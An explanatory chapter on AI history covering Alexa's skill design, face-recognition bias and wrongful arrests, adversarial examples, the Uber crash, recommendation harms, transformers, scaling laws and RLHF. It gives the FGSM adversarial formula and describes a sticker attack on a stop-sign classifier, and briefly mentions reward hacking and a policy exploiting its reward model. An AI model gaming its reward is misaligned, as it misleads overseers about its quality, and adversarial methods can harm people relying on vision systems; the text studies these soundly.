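A new skill has no users, so its developer has no recordings of real requests. In the horoscope example, the developer writes four sample sentences, such as "what is the horoscope for {Sign}" and "get me my horoscope". The developer also lists the signs, and Amazon supplies a ready-made slot type for dates. Software then inserts the signs and dates into the slots in the sample sentences. With twelve signs and only the seven days of the week as dates, the four samples produce 109 different sentences.

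The kit's exact matcher guarantees that Alexa will recognise any sentence that fits one of the samples. For other wordings, such as "what can Leo expect on Friday", a statistical model trained on the generated sentences makes a guess. Amazon's existing information about people, places and other things helps this model handle words the developer never listed. Training had to take only minutes so that developers could test changes quickly, which Kumar and colleagues say conflicted with the need for accuracy.

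### One voice, many separate parts

Alexa used a collection of *domains*, such as music, books and weather, each with its own models and list of intents. It seemed general because every request began with the same wake word and every answer came in the same voice, but no part of the system had a general understanding of what the user wanted. Su and colleagues give the example of "play Moana", which could refer to an album, a book or a film. The Books models gave the request a score of 0.6 and the Music models 0.7. Another component combined such scores with scores for the intent and the name, then ranked the possible interpretations.

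Unlike Alexa, Google's translation system used a single neural network from input to output, Quoc Le, one of its developers, told Scientific American. Kumar and colleagues accept that such networks often perform better, but argue that separate parts are easier to update independently. Separation also protected Amazon's own features from badly made skills, so users had to enable a skill such as Kayak's before it would work.

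*A Scalable Neural Shortlisting-Reranking Approach for Large-Scale Domain Classification* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes set phrases such as "Ask ALLRECIPES, how can I bake an apple pie?" as a stopgap. The team at Amazon removed the skill's name from such requests and trained a neural network to predict which domain should answer. Its first choice was right about 96% of the time with 20 carefully separated domains but only 81% with 1,500 overlapping ones, although the right domain was among its top five in 96% of cases. A second network could then reorder the shortlist using information such as which skills the user had enabled. Alexa's domains remained separate until Amazon built Alexa+ around language models years later.

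### A request nobody had planned for

Suppose the user, still talking to Star Signs, asks, "Will I need an umbrella on Friday?" The skill has only one intent, GetHoroscope. For years Alexa tried to match everything a user said inside a skill to one of that skill's intents, much as AlexNet had to give a photograph of a giraffe one of its 1,000 labels. The user might therefore hear Friday's horoscope. Alexa's built-in weather service could have answered, but according to Kumar and colleagues, users could not reach built-in features until the skill had ended.

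In 2018 Amazon added a "fallback" intent for requests that match none of a skill's other intents (Jeffress, *Use the New Fallback Intent to Respond Gracefully to Unexpected Customer Requests*, 2018). This gave skills the "something else" option that AlexNet lacked, but it did not help them answer those requests. Amazon's *How to Add FallbackIntent Handling to Your Alexa Skill* tells developers that they will not receive the user's words. It advises them to have the skill say that it cannot help, suggest something it can do and end with a question.

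By late 2017, if Alexa's built-in features could not handle a request, Alexa could compare it with the available skills and suggest one that might help. If no suitable skill existed, someone had to define a new intent, write sample sentences for it and program the response.

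## Harms from single-purpose systems

When Alexa gives a wrong answer about the weather, the user loses a few seconds. Police forces, car developers and video sites used similar technology in settings where a mistake could do far more harm. Some harm also came from systems that worked as designed.

### Too few faces of some kinds

Training lowers the average loss, so a group with few training examples has little influence on the result. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested whether three commercial programs that label a face as male or female worked equally well for everyone. The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

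Existing test sets were poorly suited to this because 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter".

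| Program | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so 34.7% is very poor. This is hard to see in the overall figures because darker-skinned women were only 21% of the people tested, though they accounted for at least 61% of each program's errors. Some African portraits were of lower quality than the European ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru also analyzed the South African portraits separately, which were sharp and consistent. All the errors Microsoft's program made on those portraits were on darker-skinned women.

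The companies did not disclose their training data, so the study could not show that uneven data caused the errors. A 2019 test of 189 face-recognition programs by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives better evidence. Many programs wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. But some programs developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, as one would expect if training data affected the error rates.

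All three companies released new versions within seven months of the *Gender Shades* results. When the test was repeated in August 2018, the gap in error rates between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. The researchers had not given the companies the test set, so the improvement probably extended to other faces. Amazon's program, which was not in the first test, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women.

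### From a possible match to an arrest

Police use a different kind of program, which compares one face with a large database. A program that wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons would produce about ten false matches in a search of 10 million driving-licence photographs, even if the culprit is not in the database. These innocent people will also tend to look like the culprit.

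In 2018 a shoplifter took several watches from a shop in Detroit. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, describes what followed in *Williams v. City of Detroit*. Police sent a blurry still from the security video to the Michigan State Police, whose face-recognition search returned an expired licence photograph of Robert Williams as a possible match. Detroit police put his picture in a photo lineup and showed the lineup to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the same video. A detective then obtained a warrant without telling the magistrate how weak this evidence was. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for thirty hours.

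Williams is Black, but a single case cannot show whether uneven training data or the blurry picture caused the false match. The lineup was a separate failure. It seemed to confirm the match, but the software had picked Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing his photograph with the same video was likely to pick him too. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology*, count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such lineups.

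By June 2026, 15 people were known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States after a false facial recognition match, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026). Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was arrested in Kentucky in 2024, is probably a sixteenth, because Kentucky is not among the states the ACLU names. The true number is almost certainly higher, since a suspect may never learn that police used the software. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail over bank frauds in a state she had never visited. A bank investigator in her case told police in two counties only that someone had "recognized" her.

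Yu and Wessler report that most of the people wrongly arrested are Black. Either higher false-match rates for Black people or more frequent face recognition searches of them would produce that pattern. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 police departments which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be subjected to these searches. Nobody can calculate how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest without a count of all searches.

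### A panda, a gibbon and a faint pattern

More varied training data does not protect a network from inputs designed to fool it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, the winner of the 2014 ImageNet contest, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. An input altered in this way is called an *adversarial example*. The formula is:

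x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here *x* is the original picture, *x′* the altered one, *y* the right label, *θ* the network's weights and *J* the loss. ∇ₓ *J* shows how much slightly increasing each number in the picture would raise or lower the loss. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights, but the attack changes the picture to raise it. "Sign" keeps only the direction of each change, so every number moves up or down by the same amount, ε. For the panda, ε was 0.007, roughly the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can store.

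Such small changes matter because there are so many of them. GoogLeNet's input, like AlexNet's, has 150,528 numbers. If a unit had a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 for each number, changes of 0.007 that all pushed the unit's sum in the same direction would move it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the sum by about 0.03. This helps explain why a network can classify a grainy photograph correctly and still misclassify the altered panda.

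The team also trained a network on both ordinary and adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, this cut its error on new adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, which is still high for such an easy task.

The trick also works on real objects. Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A network they had trained classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. They knew the network's weights, which someone attacking a commercial car usually wouldn't know.

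### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Even without an attacker, a self-driving car can meet a situation that its engineers did not plan for. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was more than 100 metres away. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was steadily crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing.

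The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the car began to slow with 0.2 seconds left. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test software was driving.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The false labels are therefore only part of the explanation. Software that kept a record of Herzberg's positions could have braked much earlier, even without identifying her as a pedestrian.

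### Clicks and viewing time as stand-ins

A recommendation system can predict accurately and still do harm if it predicts the wrong thing. A video site may want to show people videos they will be glad they watched, but its records mostly contain clicks and viewing times. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes one neural network that narrows millions of videos down to a few hundred and another that ranks those by expected viewing time.

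YouTube's engineers preferred viewing time because ranking by clicks often promotes videos with deceptive titles. Suppose 10% of people click on a misleading video and leave after 30 seconds, while 4% click on an honest one and watch for five minutes. The misleading video gets more clicks, but people watch it for an average of 3 seconds each time the site shows it, compared with 12 for the honest one. Viewing time is still an imperfect measure of what viewers value, since people can spend an hour on videos that make them angry and later regret it. A similar gap between what designers measure and what they want leads to reward hacking in agents.

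*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological feed. The ranked feed showed more political posts that expressed anger or attacked the other side, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. This is good evidence that the ranking did not work as intended, but it does not show that anyone's beliefs changed.

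Experiments on whether recommendation algorithms change people's beliefs give mixed results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Liu and colleagues (2025) also found little effect on opinions when they gave nearly 9,000 people slanted recommendations on a site that resembled YouTube, though each person used it only briefly.

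Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered people's feeds for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Showing fewer posts hostile to the other party made people feel warmer towards it by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing more had the opposite effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) found that switching the ranked feed on for seven weeks moved some opinions in a conservative direction, while switching it off had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that people kept following accounts they had found through it. If so, experiments that only switch a ranked feed off, as the Facebook one did, will tend to underestimate the feed's earlier effects.

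The evidence therefore supports small effects that depend on the platform and the posts it favours, but not the claim that recommendations routinely turn ordinary viewers into extremists. No experiment has measured the effect of ten years of use.

### Children's voices on Amazon's servers

Alexa's speech recognition improves with more recordings, which gives Amazon a reason to keep them. In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Amazon of violating children's privacy law. According to the complaint, Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and even then it sometimes kept the written transcripts. The FTC noted that children speak differently from adults, which made their recordings valuable for training Alexa to understand children.

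Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The settlement required it to delete inactive child accounts and barred it from improving its products with data that people had asked it to delete. The case did not involve a mistake by Alexa, so more accurate speech recognition would not have prevented it.

### Rules, tests and what continued into 2026

More than 20 US cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of face recognition, according to Yu and Wessler, and the EU AI Act restricts it in public places. Detroit limited police use instead of banning it. White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a match, or on a match followed by a photo lineup. A court can enforce the agreement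 for four years.

Written rules on face recognition do not always work. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, had a rule that a match was only a lead when one of its detectives had Osorio arrested, according to his complaint. In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit go ahead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling, which held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not gone to trial.

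NIST's tests let buyers compare face recognition programs' error rates between groups, and in 2019 some of the most accurate programs already showed very small differences. Wrongful arrests have still continued. The latest on Yu and Wessler's list was in Orlando, Florida, in August 2025. Better software makes each comparison more reliable, but larger databases and poor pictures make wrong matches more likely, and an officer can still skip the rest of the investigation.

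Adversarial examples also remain a problem. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached only about 74% accuracy against a standard set of attacks on small colour photographs, even after very large training runs. Self-driving cars have improved much more. A 2025 study by the robotaxi company Waymo, covering 56.7 million miles, found that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Unusual situations still cause problems, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses.

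Large platforms still rank posts and videos by predicted engagement, although EU law now requires the biggest ones to offer a feed not based on a user's profile. In March 2025, while preparing to launch Alexa+, Amazon removed a setting that let owners of some Echo speakers prevent their voice recordings from being sent to its servers.

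## How predicting text produced one model for many tasks

Alexa needed a new intent for every new kind of request, but language models can take on many kinds that nobody prepared them for. They start with *pretraining*, in which a neural network predicts the next piece of a text and training adjusts its weights based on what actually comes next. OpenAI's GPT-3 made 300 billion of these predictions during pretraining.

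### The loss on "I really like chocolate"

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, much like the wordpieces in Google Translate. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the number of distinct tokens at about 50,000 for GPT-3 and 100,000 for its successor, GPT-4. Given any opening text, the network's last layer produces the probability that each token comes next.

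Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", "like" 0.25 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like". The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which gives 2.30, 1.39 and 3.91. The average, 2.53, is the model's loss on the sentence, also called its *log-perplexity*. If training doubles the probability of "chocolate" to 0.04, the average falls to 2.30. The loss can never reach zero on ordinary text, because more than one word can follow the same opening, such as "chocolate" or "cheese" after "I really like".

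Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer to every prediction. The ImageNet organisers had to pay people to vote on each picture, whereas a page of 500 tokens supplies 499 training examples for free. Each answer can also carry more information. A token chosen from 50,000 can carry up to about 16 bits, compared with ten for an ImageNet label, though the actual amount is lower and falls as the model learns which tokens to expect.

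To lower its loss, a model must learn more than grammar. Predicting "Lisbon" in "The capital of Portugal is Lisbon" requires a fact, and predicting "56" in "Seven times eight is 56" requires arithmetic or a memorised table. A large enough collection of text also includes examples of a great many tasks, such as translation exercises in phrase books and exam questions with answers on school websites.

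### Queries, keys and values

Google's 2016 translation system had to process a sentence one piece at a time. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed this step-by-step processing and built a network, the *transformer*, mainly out of attention. In a transformer, the vector for each token collects information from the other tokens in the same text. The network multiplies each vector by learned weights to get three new ones: a *query*, which represents what the token needs from others, a *key*, which other tokens' queries are compared with, and a *value*, the information it passes on. The formula is:

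Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *d* is the length of each query and key. For example, in the phrase "river bank" with *d* = 4, the query for "bank" might be (1, 0, 1, 1), the key for "river" (2, 1, 1, 1) and the key for "bank" (0, 3, 1, −1). Multiplying the query by each key, number by number, and adding up the results gives 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4 for "river" and 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 for "bank". Dividing both by √*d*, which is 2, gives scores of 2 and 0. The *softmax*, the same calculation that produced the weights in the dog-walker example, turns these scores into weights of 0.88 for "river" and 0.12 for "bank".

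If the value for "river" is (10, 0) and the value for "bank" is (0, 10), the result is 0.88 × (10, 0) + 0.12 × (0, 10) = (8.8, 1.2). A shortcut like those in deep image networks combines this result with the original vector for "bank". Later layers therefore receive different numbers for this "bank" than for the "bank" in "savings bank".

Without the division by √*d*, the weights would have been 0.98 and 0.02. Each query in the 2017 network had 64 numbers, and longer vectors tend to produce larger scores. Larger scores push the weights so close to 0 or 1 that adjusting the network hardly changes them, which slows training.

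Each layer runs eight such calculations side by side, with separate weights, so that a token's vector can combine several kinds of information. A small fully connected network then processes each vector separately. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the transformer adds numbers that encode each token's position. When the transformer predicts text, a mask blocks attention to later tokens because they would reveal the answer.

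This design trains quickly because a transformer layer processes all the tokens in a text together, in a few large multiplications of the kind GPUs do best. A recurrent network needs 1,000 steps, one after another, for a text of 1,000 tokens. Because of the mask, one pass through the transformer also produces a prediction at every position. Vaswani and colleagues trained the larger of their two main transformers in 3.5 days on eight GPUs, and it reached a BLEU score of 41.8 on the public English-to-French test. The best version of Google's 2016 system had reached 41.16 with about 48 times as much compute.

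The speed-up applies mainly to training. A trained model still generates one token at a time, since each depends on the one before. Attention also compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation attention needs.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI trained transformers on ordinary text instead of translated sentences. GPT-1 (2018) had about 100 million parameters and needed *fine-tuning*, meaning further training on labelled examples of each task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that this typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. Every task started from the same pretrained model, but each fine-tuned copy was again close to a single-purpose system.

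OpenAI tried to do without fine-tuning in GPT-2 (2019), a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had rated well. A filter meant to keep only English text missed about 10 megabytes of French, and GPT-2 could translate a little between the two languages. But its results were mostly poor. It correctly answered 4% of the factual questions in a set called Natural Questions.

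GPT-3 (2020) had almost the same design, with 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, and could take in up to 2,048 tokens at once. About 60% of its training examples came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which the team filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from books, Wikipedia and pages linked on Reddit. The team sampled more heavily from the sources it considered better, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but less than half of the filtered web pages.

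### A task set by examples in the prompt

The text a user gives to a language model is called a *prompt*. To have GPT-3 translate single words, a user could write:

> house → maison
>
> dog → chien
>
> cheese →

When a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and ends with "cheese", the most likely next word is "fromage", so the model translates by continuing the text. A different prompt can set a different task without changing the model's weights, whereas AlexNet needed more training to recognise a new category, such as giraffes. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples. They leave open whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognises one it met in training. In the French case it must mostly be recognising the task, because the three examples don't include the French word for cheese.

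| Test | GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| Translating French to English (BLEU) | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| Translating English to French (BLEU) | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| High-school English exams (RACE) | 46.8% | 90.0% |
| Whether a word means the same in two sentences (WiC) | 49.4% | 76.1% |

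The TriviaQA result is striking because the earlier system could search 21 million documents, while GPT-3 could use only the information stored in its weights. The French-to-English result is less impressive than it looks, because the team doubted that 35.0 was the best score anyone had achieved. On the WiC test, where guessing gives 50%, several other wordings of the task did not help. GPT-3 was also weak on other tests that compare two sentences.

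On LAMBADA, which asks for the final word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples. Adding examples to the prompt helped because many passages could continue in several sensible ways, and the examples showed that the answer had to be a single final word. The same examples lowered the accuracy of the study's smallest model, with 125 million parameters, by almost 20 points. The ability to use examples this way evidently came with size.

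Some test questions may have been in GPT-3's training text. The team had tried to remove them, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. The team later analyzed the overlap and found that it had little effect on scores for most of the tests.

### Why OpenAI expected a bigger model to work

A few months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and compared their losses. The shape of a network hardly mattered. One with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. What mattered was the number of parameters, the amount of text and the amount of compute. With enough text, the loss *L* depended on the number of parameters *N* as follows:

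L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant that depends on how the text is divided into tokens. Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a reduction of about 16%. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times the parameters. A relationship of this kind is a *power law*, which appears as a straight line when both scales are logarithmic (Weng 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*). Developers can therefore train a series of small models, draw the line and estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it. Brown and colleagues tested this with GPT-3, extending the trend to about 100 times as much compute, and found at most a slight departure from the line.

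The same work gives a simple way to estimate compute. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the network makes its prediction. Calculating the corrections takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all. Training GPT-3 therefore took about

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations,

roughly 14,000 times as many as the large translation transformer of 2017. AlphaGo's chips would have needed more than ten months.

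Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that parameters and text should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters and had used about the same compute on far less text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces much of the disagreement to Kaplan's 2020 study using small models and not counting the parameters that turn tokens into vectors.

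Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, and GPT-3 on only 1.7. At Chinchilla's ratio, the compute used to train GPT-3 would have suited a model with about 50 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's size, trained on about a trillion tokens.

Researchers only partly understand why the loss follows a power law. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict how fast the loss falls as the amount of training text grows. They use two properties of the text: how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much a longer context helps to predict the next token. Their formula closely matched results from small models trained on children's stories or Wikipedia articles.

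A scaling law also holds only for a given method and kind of data, and both have improved. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better network designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. They used about 10¹⁹ operations to train each model, so the split may differ for the largest models.

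### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of text. Two days later METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It reports that the data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical correct token used to become about 2% more probable each year, and now becomes about 17% more probable.

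A power law would not predict this from steady growth in compute. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same percentage, so the yearly falls should slowly shrink as the loss gets smaller. Either OpenAI began increasing its compute much faster, or its methods and data improved, or the measurement is misleading.

According to a forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research in several larger training runs in quick succession. If so, much of the acceleration is OpenAI catching up, and the pace may not last. The flat stretch before 2026 fits this account well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and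 GPT-5.2.

The same commentary reports two doubts about the measurement. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI may not have corrected for switching to a larger list of tokens with GPT-4o in 2024. Tokens on a larger list tend to be longer and so harder to predict. Without a correction, this would hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the change in 2026. But the switch is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference, and most of the recent fall came long after it.

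### What does text prediction teach?

A falling loss shows that a model predicts text better, but people have disagreed since GPT-3 about what else it shows. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that a language model combines sequences of words according to their probability, without reference to meaning ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Bender and Koller had made the underlying argument in 2020 with a story about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to impersonate one of them, but when the other asks how to use some sticks to fight off a bear, it can't help because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

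Part of the answer is that the octopus saw only two people's messages, whereas the web has plenty of text about bears, including what to do when one attacks. But this would not satisfy Bender and Koller, who hold that no amount of text can supply the connection between words and things.

Better evidence comes from text simple enough to check. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, but the researchers could work out from its internal numbers which squares held a black piece, a white piece or nothing. When they changed those numbers to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. Learning to predict moves had given the network something very like a model of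 the board, at least for a game with 64 squares and strict rules.

A second dispute is about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In the GPT-3 study, accuracy in arithmetic jumped between the 13-billion-parameter model and the 175-billion-parameter one, and on a hard test of logical inference every smaller model did no better than guessing. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) and argued that nobody could have predicted them from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps result from how researchers score the tests.

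Suppose larger and larger models get each digit of a sum right 50%, 70%, 90% and 99% of the time. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, and errors are independent, the scores are 3%, 17%, 59% and 95%. Steady improvement on single digits then looks like a leap on whole answers. This probably explains much of the arithmetic result, but the leap in usefulness is still real, because a bank or an engineer needs the whole number to be right. Researchers also often find the smooth measure only afterwards. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would arrive at which loss.

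By 2026 language models were solving open problems in mathematics, whose solutions they cannot have copied from their training text. This is hard to reconcile with the parrot description if that description is a claim about what such systems can do. Proving more theorems won't show whether they grasp meaning in Bender and Koller's sense.

The mathematics is also limited evidence about text prediction alone, because these models had a lot of reinforcement learning after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss, GPT-4o and the later o3. Their overall capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) covers 19 open models, whose weights are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026.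 Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. This suggests that roughly half of the recent progress in open models came from something other than better prediction, although the estimate is uncertain and may not apply to the leading companies' models.

Kaplan (2026), who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly considers loss a good forecast of a model's strength after pretraining, but one that leaves out the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and be helpful (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A model fresh from pretraining may not even answer a question. If someone asks it for the capital of Portugal, it may continue with a question about the capital of Spain, because quiz questions often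 follow one another in its training text.

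## How a text predictor was turned into ChatGPT

GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives the example prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 added more requests of the same kind, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, gave an answer that began "People went to the moon".

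Customers could sometimes get GPT-3 to answer a request by putting examples or a suitable introduction before it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) mentions that two of the InstructGPT researchers competed to find the best introduction, each spending an hour on it. InstructGPT was meant to make such tricks unnecessary.

### Three steps from GPT-3 to InstructGPT

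OpenAI used *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a method that researchers had first tried on simulated robots and Atari games. In RLHF, the reward comes from a model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations of good answers. About 40 contractors, called labellers, wrote these answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. The calculation was the same as in pretraining, but the text to predict was now a helpful answer to a request. The labellers also wrote most of the prompts for this step, because GPT-3's customers rarely sent it plain instructions. The rest came from customers who had tried an early version of InstructGPT on a test page.

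**Step 2: a reward model.** A demonstration shows one good answer but not how much worse another would be. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers therefore ranked between four and nine answers, most of them written by the model from step 1. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs to learn from, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The team used the pairs to train a second network, the *reward model*. This was a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a new last layer, which gave a single score, *r*, instead of a probability for every token. The loss for each pair was:

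loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*), which turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a labeller would prefer the first answer. Suppose a labeller prefers a clear answer about the moon landing to a rambling one, and the reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were the other way round, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would reduce the loss by raising the clear answer's score and lowering the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

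The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers whose rankings had not been used in training. That is close to the best one could expect, given how often people disagree.

**Step 3: reinforcement learning.** The model from step 1 answered customers' prompts, and the reward model scored each answer. Training then made high-scoring answers more likely. No person had to read these answers, so the labellers' rankings could guide training on about 256,000 of them.

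The reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and a network trained to raise its score may find answers that score well and read badly. Google had met a mild form of this problem when extra training raised its translator's BLEU score but not the human ratings. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model produced by step 1:

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

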